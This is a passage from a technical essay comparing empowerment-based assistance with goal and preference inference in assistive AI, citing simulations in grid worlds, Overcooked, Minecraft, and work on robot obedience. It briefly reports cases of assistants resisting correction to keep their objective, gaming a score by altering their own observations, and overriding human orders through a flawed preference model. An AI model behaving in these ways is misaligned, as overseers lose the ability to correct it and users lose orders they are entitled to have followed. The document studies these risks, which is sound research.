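3. It adjusts the networks so that φ and φ′ each fit the true future better than the false ones. Researchers call this contrastive learning.
4. After enough training, multiplying φ and ψ entry by entry and adding up the results gives the logarithm of a ratio: how likely that future is after this state and these actions, compared with how likely it is in general. Doing the same with φ′ gives the ratio without the person's action.
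5. The program subtracts the second logarithm from the first. What remains shows how much the person's action changed the chance of that future, and its average is the mutual information.
6. The robot uses the difference as its reward in reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose someone is equally likely to head for B or C. Heading for C makes them twice as likely to end up there as they were before, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The same holds for B, so the average is 1 bit, which matches the direct calculation.

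This method needs no map of the world and no list of action sequences, so it can handle large state spaces, including images. Training is slower, taking 5 to 10 hours per run on a workstation graphics card. The robot also has to learn by trial and error alongside the person, and the experiments used only simulated people. The networks determine each ratio only up to a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of the robot's policies but means the raw output isn't a reliable count of bits. In the grid tests, leaving the robot's action out of the networks made learning significantly worse, especially with many obstacles.

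For a writing assistant, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) simplifies the calculation by setting γ to 0, so that only the immediate effect of the person's next piece of text counts. The text's empowerment can then be no larger than its entropy, or unpredictability. The method estimates this entropy with a language model that stands in for the person. If the model gave the next words a probability of 98%, they would carry about 0.03 bits, and the assistant could write them without reducing the person's influence much. At a probability of one in eight, they would carry 3 bits. These numbers depend on how well the model predicts this particular writer, so an unusual phrase that the writer uses all the time would look like an important choice.

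Newer methods try to get closer to the maximum. Garg and colleagues train a policy to be as influential as possible and estimate its score from recorded data alone. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) learns a set of distinct skills and uses their effective empowerment as a lower bound on potential empowerment. Both methods measure an agent's influence over its own future, so using them for assistance would require a way to learn what a person could do.

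### How the designer's choices change the score

All of these estimators depend on a time horizon. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 10-by-10 maze in which empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. Over a single step, a person in a tiny cell can score as high as one in an open field if no wall is directly next to them. Over a hundred steps, the person can reach every square from every other, so all squares score the same and the measure gives no guidance. A useful horizon lies between these extremes, and by choosing it, a designer decides how soon an option has to be available to count.

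How states are described matters just as much. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions count as one if the state records only which page is open, because they have the same result, but they count as two if it also records the feeling in each hand. In another example from the survey, an agent can push a box around a grid. Every square has the same empowerment if the state leaves out the box's position, but squares near the box have more if the state includes it, even though the agent's physical abilities haven't changed.

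*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. For an assistant, the selection can determine who gets help. Suppose the room behind C has ten chairs, and the designer records which chair the person is sitting in but no such detail for the room behind B. Opening C alone then gives the person eleven possible states, or 3.46 bits, if there is enough time to sit down and only the chairs count as places in that room. Opening B alone still gives 1 bit. A robot that can open only one door will now choose C, whatever the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a board of switches that is irrelevant to all of the person's goals scores higher than an interface that serves all of them.

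*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person and the robot observe the same states, and warns of problems if the robot can restrict its own observations. The robot might then raise its score by changing what it observes instead of what the person can do.

When states are continuous, measuring options requires deciding how finely to distinguish outcomes. Without noise, a position on a line can carry infinitely many bits, since each tiny difference counts as a separate outcome. Garg and colleagues describe a related problem for an agent with K skills. In a deterministic world, the score reaches its ceiling whenever the paths produced by the skills never meet, even if they are very close together. They add noise to the actions so that nearly identical futures overlap. The amount of noise sets how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different, and a distance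 too small to matter when crossing a room could matter a great deal when threading a needle.

Rounding positions to a grid also sets the precision, but it can make equivalent positions look different. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, a step left rounds to 1 and a step right rounds to 2, while from 1.0 both steps round to 1. The agent seems to have more influence at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. Continuous worlds also pose a problem beyond measurement. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have unlimited empowerment and still give an agent almost no ability to adapt to a new reward.

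Potential empowerment also requires assumptions about what the person can do. In Du and colleagues' grid world, the robot assumes the person can move into any free neighbouring square. If a robot made a similar assumption about stairs while helping someone in a wheelchair, it would already count the rooms upstairs as reachable, so calling the lift would not increase the empowerment it measures. Effective empowerment avoids this error by using the actions people actually take, but the assistant then has to recognise those actions, which may be hard outside a simulation.

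## Why could ignoring the goal beat estimating it?

An options score ignores what a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. An assistant with a correct prior, a correct model of the person and unlimited computing power can't do worse on average by using that evidence. So when a structural proxy like an options score does better on average than estimating the goal, at least one of those conditions must have failed.

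### Why free evidence shouldn't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, explains it for a decision-maker who always picks the action with the highest expected value. Good's inequality is

Σ p(x) · max V(f | x) ≥ max V(f)

where x is something the decision-maker might learn, p(x) is its probability, f is an action and V is that action's expected value. The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. After learning x, the decision-maker can still take the action that looked best beforehand. Averaged over everything it might learn, that action is worth exactly what it was worth at the start, so switching only when another action looks better can't lower the average.

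Suppose a robot can open door B fully, open door C fully, or hold both half open. The person is equally likely to want either door. Opening the right door is worth 1, opening the wrong one is worth 0, and holding both half open is worth 0.8. Without evidence, the robot should hold both half open. It should do the same if it sees a cue that is right 73% of the time, because following the cue is worth only 0.73 on average. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the robot should open the indicated door, which is worth 0.9 on average. No cue can lower the average for a robot that infers the goal below 0.8, because it can still choose to hold both doors half open.

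Good assumes that learning is free. The philosopher Wheeler argues that in every apparent exception to Good's result, learning only appears to be free. An assistant, for example, might have to interrupt the person with a question. Neth points to another assumption, that the decision-maker is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A decision-maker with some doubt about this can rationally turn down free and relevant information.

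If the robot treats the 73% cue as 95% reliable, it opens the indicated door every time and averages 0.73, but it would have averaged 0.8 by ignoring the cue. A designer who suspects this kind of overconfidence has a good reason to withhold the cue. Neth also notes that Good's argument doesn't work for decisions about whether someone else should learn more, which is the kind of decision the designer faces.

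Simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) show how much an assistant's model of the person can matter. A robot helped simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. With a correct model of how they learned, the robot improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies. When it wrongly assumed that people already chose well apart from some noise, its inferences could leave them worse off than no help. The simulations compared the robot's help only with no assistance, so they don't directly show how inference compares with structural proxies.

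The argument also fails when computing power is limited. Laidlaw and colleagues give this limit as one reason why researchers had tried assistance games only in simple settings. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, if the person has ten possible goals and the person and assistant have five actions each, a single exchange already has 5¹⁵ possible pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. But their 63% limit on what any efficient algorithm can guarantee applies equally to those that use structural proxies, and empowerment also takes a lot of computation. Limited computation favors a proxy only when an assistant can approximate the proxy more accurately than it can approximate the best use of the evidence.

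### Keeping options open while uncertain

An ideal assistant that doesn't yet know the goal will often behave as if it were protecting options. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the assistant acts for a while before the human completely reveals the reward. They prove that the assistant's expected reward splits into two parts, both averaged over the goals it considers possible. The first is the reward it collects before the human reveals the goal. The second is how well it could then pursue each goal from wherever it has ended up.

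If every state has the same average reward, the assistant should consider only its later ability to pursue the possible goals. Turner and colleagues compare this to a driver without a passenger, who waits within easy reach of many likely customers.

When the human has a fixed chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the assistant can act as if each state s had the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · (average reward of s) + p · (average best future reward from s)

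and discount the future more heavily, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. The smaller p is, the less weight options get. If the human is never going to reveal anything, keeping options open for later has no value, and the assistant should simply maximise the average reward.

Take a robot that can open either door, but opening one jams the other. It thinks the person wants C with probability 0.6, and each step of delay costs 10% of the value. Opening C now is worth 0.6. Waiting for the person to reveal the goal is worth

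0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

which is more than 0.6 if p is above one in six. If the robot were 90% sure of C, waiting would never be better, whatever p was. A rule that only forbade irreversible changes would make the robot wait in both cases.

The two approaches therefore lead to the same behaviour early on and diverge as evidence arrives. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) criticises existing low-impact methods for penalising an entire plan if its impact is large, without considering that the agent could learn more on the way. The paper favours an agent that starts on the plan, pauses just before it destroys an option, and then gets more information about the reward.

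The agreement is also limited because the human in Turner and colleagues' game only communicates, so the options that matter are the assistant's own. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant sharing an environment with people might prevent anyone from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. An assistant that protects the person's options would have no such incentive, unless its measure of those options left out the ability to correct it.

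### A break-even rule

Many practical assistants don't weigh every action as Good's decision-maker does. They pick the likeliest goal and act on it. A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how accurate such an assistant must be to beat a structural proxy. Let correct help be worth 1, wrong help w, and the proxy v for any goal. If the assistant identifies the goal correctly with probability a, its help is worth a + (1 − a)w on average. This exceeds v when

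a > (v − w) / (1 − w)

as long as w is less than 1. With v = 0.8, as for the half-open doors, the thresholds are:

| Result of wrong help | w | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as correct help | 0.5 | 60% |
| Worthless | 0 | 80% |
| As harmful as correct help is useful | −1 | 90% |

An assistant that guesses a person's goal correctly 85% of the time should act on its guess when a mistake would only waste effort, but not when it would do serious damage. An undo button makes wrong guesses less harmful, so it strengthens the case for inferring the goal even though the guesses are no more accurate.

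The value of v depends on how many goals a single action can serve. If a robot can open every door without any drawback, v is close to 1 and even an excellent guesser has almost nothing to gain. If it can open only one door out of a hundred, and the person is equally likely to want any of them, v is 0.01. If w is 0, guessing correctly 2% of the time is then twice as good as using the proxy. Having many possible goals makes inference harder, but it can weaken the proxy just as much when the assistant has to choose among them.

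An assistant can also guess only when it is confident. Suppose that half of the cues are 95% reliable and the rest 60%, and that wrong help is worthless. Guessing every time averages 0.775, and holding both doors half open gives 0.8. A robot that guesses on the reliable cues and otherwise holds both doors half open averages 0.875. Interface designers have long used this idea. Horvitz discusses it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, using the example of LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings. As Mutlu summarizes it in a lecture, two threshold probabilities determine whether a program should act, ask the user or do nothing.

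This combination works only if the assistant's confidence is roughly right, and misspecification can make it confidently wrong. More data may then make its guesses less accurate. Suppose someone is heading for C, on the right, but furniture forces them to take 60% of their steps to the left, toward B. A robot that doesn't know about the furniture expects most steps to go toward the goal, so it picks the door that most steps went toward. It picks correctly 40% of the time after one step, about 25% of the time after 11 independent steps, and about 2% of the time after 101.

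The steps themselves are informative. If people heading for B take 80% of their steps to the left, a robot that knew how often people heading for each goal step left would identify either goal about 99% of the time after 101 steps. More data removes errors due to chance, but a robot with a wrong model keeps inferring the same wrong goal.

### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

The break-even rule takes v as given, and a designer needs some reason to think that it is high. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers one in its Theorem 3.1, which links effective empowerment to reward:

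√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and J is the reward the person gets, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over possible goals and starting points. The theorem assumes that:

- possible goals are spread evenly over the states, so the person is no more likely to value one state than another;
- the person and the robot can eventually reach every state;
- the horizon is long, which means that γ is close to 1;
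- the person makes Boltzmann choices with some β above 0, given how the robot actually behaves.

Over a long horizon, a single action has little effect on where the person ends up. The action still helps predict the distant future, because the person's goal influences both. The proof therefore bounds empowerment by how much information actions carry about the goal. A Boltzmann person's actions reveal a lot about the goal only if some choices are much better for them than others, and such a person tends to pick the better ones.

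The theorem depends on its assumption about the person. Controls that swap the person's choice every time carry as much information as perfect ones, but someone who keeps using them as before never gets what they want. The theorem excludes this case because a Boltzmann person would know about the swap, though a new user might not.

The proof also has a gap. The paper shows that one Boltzmann choice can carry at most (β/e)² nats of information about the goal (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It then multiplies this limit by the square of the person's average reward to get a tighter limit, which can fail. In an example with two equally likely doors, the person gets a reward of 1 for moving toward the correct one, and β = 1. The person's move carries about 0.11 nats, but the tighter limit is only 0.07. The tighter limit holds when the average reward is already 1, but then the theorem adds nothing.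 The theorem needs further conditions, and for now it is better evidence that empowerment and reward are related than that one guarantees the other.

Even if the bound holds, raising empowerment need not raise the reward, because the bound only sets a minimum. With β = 1, an empowerment of 0.01 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 0.04 nats guarantees at least 0.54. A robot that gives its user 0.01 nats could still deliver an average reward of 0.60, while one that gives 0.04 nats delivers only 0.55.

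A robot that does well on average can still fail a particular person. Suppose one robot gives people a 90% chance of reaching each of nine rooms and no chance of reaching a tenth, while another gives them an 80% chance of reaching each of the ten. The first has the better average, 81% against 80%, but is useless to someone who wants the tenth room. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the theorem to agents built on language models. Its result also applies to reward averaged over goals, and assumes that rewards are uniform over states.

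### A broad prior over goals

The theorem assumes that goals are evenly spread, which is a prior, and an assistant that infers goals also starts with a prior. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that other distributions of goals would need a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. To supply that term, a designer would have to estimate what people want.

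Ordinary empowerment has a similar interpretation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and ζ is a number that sets how much reliable success counts. The sum runs over a list of possible goals. Suppose every outcome the person can reach is on the list, and they could attain any of them with certainty and without discounting. Then each C(g) is 1 and the power is log₂ N, which is exactly the empowerment of someone with N reachable outcomes in a deterministic world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give the formula a Bayesian reading. With ζ = 1, it is a constant plus the logarithm of the person's chance of success when their goal is drawn at random from the list, with every goal equally likely.

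Empowerment matches power less closely once chance plays a part. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues counted every outcome as a possible goal and ranked 50 states in each environment. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on power was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The logarithm in empowerment also makes a robot that maximises it cautious. The robot prefers a guaranteed choice of four rooms, worth 2 bits, to a coin toss between one room and nine, worth 1.58 bits on average, although the coin toss gives access to five rooms on average.

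A broad prior is a sensible start when people's goals vary widely and nobody has good evidence about them. It is badly wrong when a few goals account for most of what people do. Suppose a robot can clear only one of two corridors, and one leads to nine rooms while the other leads only to the kitchen. If all ten rooms are equally likely goals, clearing the first corridor helps 90% of the time, but if the person is going to the kitchen 95% of the time, it helps only 5% of the time. In the second case, a robot that guessed the goal with 60% accuracy would do far better, and so would one that assumed the person was going where they went yesterday.

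The designer's list of goals can also make the prior wrong. If the designer lists each of ten chairs in a room as a separate goal, one room becomes ten goals. Other goals may be missing from the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that "never enter the room" describes a whole path, so no set of states can represent it unless each state also records what happened before. A robot that treats the room behind a locked door as another possible destination doesn't help someone who wants the door to stay locked.

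## What happened when both were tested in simulated assistance tasks?

In a simulation, researchers choose the person's goal, so they can measure exactly how often an assistant helped the person reach it. They also choose how the person behaves and the penalty for a mistake, and those choices can determine which approach does better.

### A person trapped by blocks

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues put a simulated person on a grid with blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could push a block to any free neighbouring square. The person always tried to move closer to the goal, and a trial failed if they hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps.

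Du and colleagues report two starting positions in detail because they reasoned that trapped people need help most. In one, two blocks shut the person into a corner. In the other, four blocks surrounded them in the centre of the grid. Each assistant had 100 trials with random goals. The inferring assistant kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every action the person took. It considered either two candidates or every square on the grid. The empowerment assistant moved blocks to increase the number of arrangements the person's movements could lead to, without using a list of candidate goals.

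| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers, two candidates, goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance used in place of empowerment | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

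The step counts are averages over successful trials only. The assistant with every square on its list looks faster in the centre than the one with a short, correct list because its average leaves out the half of its trials that failed. With 100 trials per row, the difference between 50% and 55% could easily be chance, but the gap between either figure and 100% could not.

The assistant that listed every square couldn't have left out the true goal, so its failures came from goal ambiguity. The assistant with the wrong pair of candidates failed because of misspecification.

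Empowerment never failed, but in the centre it took nearly twice as many steps as correct inference. Whether it is the better choice depends on how many steps a failure takes. If each failure in the centre counts as the full 1,000 steps, inference averages about 452 steps when its list of two candidates misses the goal, and empowerment is quicker overall if that happens in more than about one in 200 trials. If the person can instead end a failure by pointing at the block causing it, which adds ten steps, inference averages only 7.8 steps when the goal is missing. Empowerment is then quicker only if the list misses the goal more than about 43% of the time.

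### Could better inference have escaped?

In every failure, the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and moved a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited beside it. Du and colleagues write that the person could then do nothing more to reveal the goal, so the assistant left the block there until time ran out. An assistant using empowerment would move the block, because a block right next to the person reduces the number of places they can go.

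But waiting is evidence against every goal the person could still approach, because someone who could get closer to their goal would usually do so. For example, a person might have five choices, four moves and staying put, in a Boltzmann model with β at 1, the best choice worth 1 and the others worth 0. If the goal is under the block beside them, they stay put with probability e/(e + 4), or about 0.40. If they can still walk towards it, they stay put with probability about 0.15. Each wait therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the blocked square by e. If 24 squares are equally likely at the start and the person can approach all but the blocked one, ten waits make it more than 900 times as probable as the other 23 combined.

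So an assistant with every square on its list could have escaped the loop within a few steps by treating the person's waiting as an action. The person would also wait if the goal were behind the block rather than under it, and moving the block would still be the right response.

The assistant with the wrong two candidates has a harder problem. If the person could walk toward either candidate, waiting is equally unlikely under both, so the odds between them never change. But under either one, the probability of ten waits in a row is about five in a billion. Checking how well the candidates fit the person's behavior would reveal this, and the assistant could then fall back on empowerment. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment would resolve these failures, and suggest hybrid methods as future work.

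The experiment therefore shows a fault in one simple inference method, not in inference generally. The paper gives few details of that method, and a conference reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked exactly how the method updated its probabilities. Still, the fault is realistic, because designers build assistants that ignore silence, and such an assistant can't learn from someone it has stopped from acting.

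Another reviewer pointed out that in this grid, being able to reach more states directly increases how often the person reaches the goal, and asked for tests with hazards. Choosing the goals at random also gives empowerment an advantage, because the person had no favourite square for a goal-inferring assistant to learn.

The variance score, a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation, was slower than true empowerment in both positions and failed once in the corner. Du and colleagues explain that an inaccurate measure can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal, which can also happen when an assistant guesses the wrong goal.

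### More blocks and a shared kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested the original block task, which had 2 blocks, and harder versions with 5, 7 and 10. Its robot learned by trial and error to increase the person's effective empowerment. The paper compared this robot with the older empowerment method, the goal-inference method from Du and colleagues, a reward-inference method and an assistant that acted at random.

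With two blocks, the new robot and the older empowerment method performed about equally well in the end, although the new robot learned more slowly. With more blocks, the new robot did significantly better and all the earlier methods failed. The older empowerment method did worse than acting at random. These two assistants finished at opposite ends of the ranking even though their objectives are closely related. Anyone who had tested only the older method, which uses random sampling, would have concluded that empowerment doesn't work on crowded grids.

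Looking ahead also made a large difference. The robot did far worse than the standard version when it took whichever action was most empowering at that moment, without considering later influence. Freeing someone may take several moves, and the early ones may not help on their own.

The next test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human was a program trained to imitate people's play. It picked up ingredients and cooked them while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the rewards in three kitchen layouts, averaged over 5 training runs for Coordination Ring and 15 for Cramped Room.

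| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in every layout, and in Cramped Room it scored more than twice as much as reward inference. But reward inference did about as well as random behaviour in two layouts and far worse in Cramped Room, where it scored 30 points below random. That shortfall accounts for 30 points of the 52-point gap between the two methods there. The paper doesn't analyse why reward inference did so badly, but standing in the wrong place in a narrow kitchen may be worse than wandering about.

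Comparing with the random assistant is more informative. Effective empowerment earned 21%, 40% and 32% more than the random assistant in the three layouts. These gains are real but much smaller than the headline gap in Cramped Room. The gain in Asymmetric Advantages is the least certain, at 12.6 points with a reported error of 5.4.

The reward-inference method, IQ-Learn, uses recorded behaviour to learn how valuable each action is, then derives a reward from those values. Unlike an assistant in an assistance game, it doesn't update a belief about the person's goal as they act. Its poor results are therefore evidence against using IQ-Learn for assistance, but they don't show how well a careful Bayesian assistant would have done.

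Overcooked also involves little doubt about what the person wants. The cook is always trying to prepare dishes, and a designer could specify that goal in one line. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can become useful when nobody specifies the reward, but not what happens when cooks have different goals, such as when one wants to make soup and another wants to clear the counter.

In one example from Coordination Ring, the empowering assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. The paper explains that the assistant followed the cook's lead because it was maximising the effect of the cook's actions. An assistant that knew dishes earned points might have filled the other pot first. Following the cook could be better if the cook had a reason for starting a new pot, but worse if the cook had overlooked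 the nearly full one.

### Giving another agent more choices

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) also studies whether an agent can help another without knowing its goal. Its helper learns to increase the number of states the other agent can reach in the future. The paper tests this in three simulated environments where the other agent needs help to succeed, including a game of tag in which helpers protect a player from pursuers.

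In the main comparison, the choice-maximising helpers did about as well as helpers explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better. The helpers trained to cooperate received a reward for the other agent's success, so they didn't have to guess it, and an inferring assistant could at best have recovered it. In this respect, the comparison is tougher than the ones in the block task and Overcooked.

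A helper that has the true reward can still learn badly from it. In tag, a player may escape or get caught because of something that happened many moves earlier, so a helper rewarded only for the outcome gets little guidance about which of its moves mattered. The number of places the player can reach changes with almost every move, so a choice score may do better because it is easier to learn from. A designer who knows the goal could get the same benefit by adding the score to the true reward.

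Tag also suits a choice score particularly well, because a player with nowhere to run gets caught, so having options is almost the same as achieving the goal. The comparison doesn't show how the helper would have done if the player had needed one particular place, such as a hiding spot with a single exit.

### A house that only the builder can see

The strongest evidence for inferring a person's goal when there are many possible goals comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task, where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the target design. The world has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Either player can place or break blocks. An action earns a point if it brings the building closer to the target and loses a point if it takes it further away.

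There are more than 10^400 possible houses, too many to list. AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues developed, instead uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each position, based on everything that has happened so far. The network outputs 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each position. It also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates possible sequences of its own actions and the person's responses, scores them against the predicted house, and picks the most promising action. Because the network was trained on many houses, it can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks of one wall.

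Separating prediction from action made the assistant much more helpful. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could easily build a house it could see, but it hardly helped when the house was hidden. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to place almost none. Even after Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the rewards and training to encourage building, the PPO assistant completed about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero with the same simulated builder.

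The assistants' performance also depended on which model of the person they were trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. Two assumed that people choose nearly optimal actions, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann model. Both predicted real players poorly, finishing around 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. These models used only 18 recorded sessions from five people, so in this task a modest amount of data was enough to correct a badly wrong model of behaviour.

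With the best type of simulated builder, AssistanceZero cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and slightly raised the share of the house finished. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper cut them only to 241. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build the same house alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Unlike the block task and Overcooked results, this result for inference was tested with real people.

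Some of the assistant's help may have required little inference about the individual builder. Laidlaw and colleagues note that digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the particular house, whereas adding the final decorations takes a lot. An assistant that knew what houses usually look like but ignored the player's actions might therefore have done some of the same work. The study didn't test such an assistant, but it does describe behaviour that general knowledge of houses can't explain. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

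That correction also helps explain why inference worked in Minecraft and failed on the grid. The number of possible goals can't explain the difference, because inference failed in half the trials from the centre of a small grid with every square listed as a possible goal, while AssistanceZero still helped with 10^400 possible houses. In Minecraft, a person can remove a wrong block in one action, and the assistant learns from the removal that it made a mistake. On the grid, the person couldn't move the block, and the assistant learned nothing from the waiting that followed.

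We can learn much less about misspecification from the Minecraft results. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a goal outside that collection, such as building a bridge, which the network could represent but would probably treat as unlikely.

They also did not test a structural proxy, but there are reasons to expect ordinary empowerment to do poorly on this task. Both players have unlimited blocks, and the person can break or replace almost anything nearby, so the number of arrangements the person can reach barely depends on what the assistant has built. Half of the right house would score nearly the same as a random heap of the same size. And unlike clearing a path on the grid, which served many goals at once, placing the wrong type of block in the wrong place doesn't help anyone.

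Effective empowerment might do better, because it rewards an assistant for increasing the effect of the person's actions. If the player outlines a foundation and the assistant digs it out, a few actions by the player change a large part of the world. But the score would also rise if the assistant reliably filled every outline with sand, even if the player didn't want sand.

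## When is following orders better than inferring preferences?

The assistants in these simulations couldn't receive orders, so they had to work from what the person did. When a person can give orders, the simplest way for an assistant to protect their control is to carry out each order without modeling why they gave it. An obedient assistant never overrides a good order, but it also carries out all the bad ones.

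### Why an ideal robot sometimes disobeys

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that hears an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The person and the robot play an assistance game in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of each action, such as its speed or noise, and the weights never change. The person is noisily rational, so most orders are good and some are not. In the version the paper analyses, the robot's actions don't affect which situation comes next.

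A robot that infers preferences treats each order as evidence about the weights, then takes the best action for its average estimate of them. Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, such a robot never does worse than an obedient one at any step. This follows from Good's argument, because obeying is always one of the robot's choices. The ideal robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

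Suppose someone wants door C every day but orders C on only 73% of days and B on the others. An obedient robot opens the right door 73% of the time. A robot that initially considers B and C equally likely, and opens whichever door the person has ordered more often, will be right about 95% of the time after 11 orders. It does better by refusing the occasional order for B. If the person makes mistakes more often, this robot can eventually gain a larger advantage over the obedient one, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

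The proof holds only if the robot has a correct prior and a correct model of the person's mistakes, and the person's preferences stay fixed. Now suppose the person makes no mistakes, and wants C on weekdays and B at weekends. They order C on 71% of days, so the record looks much the same as before. The inferring robot opens C every day, so it is wrong every weekend, while the obedient robot is always right.

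### Missing features and misjudged mistakes

The robot's model lacks a feature for the day of the week. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with too few features and with too many. A robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than it would have with the right ones, but it eventually reached the full advantage over simple obedience because it could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight.

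A robot may disobey orders because its model of what a person wants is missing a feature. Suppose a robot controls the volume and assumes that reward rises or falls in a straight line with volume. It can represent a preference for loud or quiet but not for medium, so it treats an order for medium as a mistake and never carries it out. Adding the square of the volume as a second feature would solve this. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include more features, though the robot will presumably need more orders to learn how much each one matters.

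A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes can be harmless, depending on how the robot learns. One method ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. Misjudging β then scales all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't change the robot's choices. The ideal robot in the theorem uses a prior, so misjudging β can change its choices. If it begins 90% sure that the person wants B, it switches to C after hearing three more orders for C than for B when β is set to 1, but after only one when β is set to 3. So the method that is best when the model is right also depends more on β being right. Both methods can still go wrong if the model of behaviour has systematic errors, such as treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy.

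### Is the person trying to teach?

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose actions to show it what they want. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared a "literal" robot, which assumes that people simply pursue their goals, with a "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that people are teaching it. Both robots infer a reward, so the literal one is not obedient in the sense used above.

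In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who isn't teaching would use the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the literal robot puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. The pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That conclusion is far too strong if the person was just walking.

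Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always rank in this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a teaching person with a pedagogic robot;
2. a teaching person with a literal robot;
3. a non-teaching person with a literal robot;
4. a non-teaching person with a pedagogic robot.

The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, and the literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching. The middle step of the proof assumes that people who try to teach a literal robot do at least as well as people who don't. The ranking means that mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher leaves the person and robot better off than the opposite mistake. Which robot to build also depends on how many people teach.

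To test this, Milli and Dragan reused data from 60 people moving through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others, the teachers, also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. The pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with the non-teachers than the literal robot was with the teachers, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the teachers, although that difference could be chance.

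With simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot. Only 70% of the real people in the teaching group fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly changed the literal robot's, but the pedagogic robot was still more accurate. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

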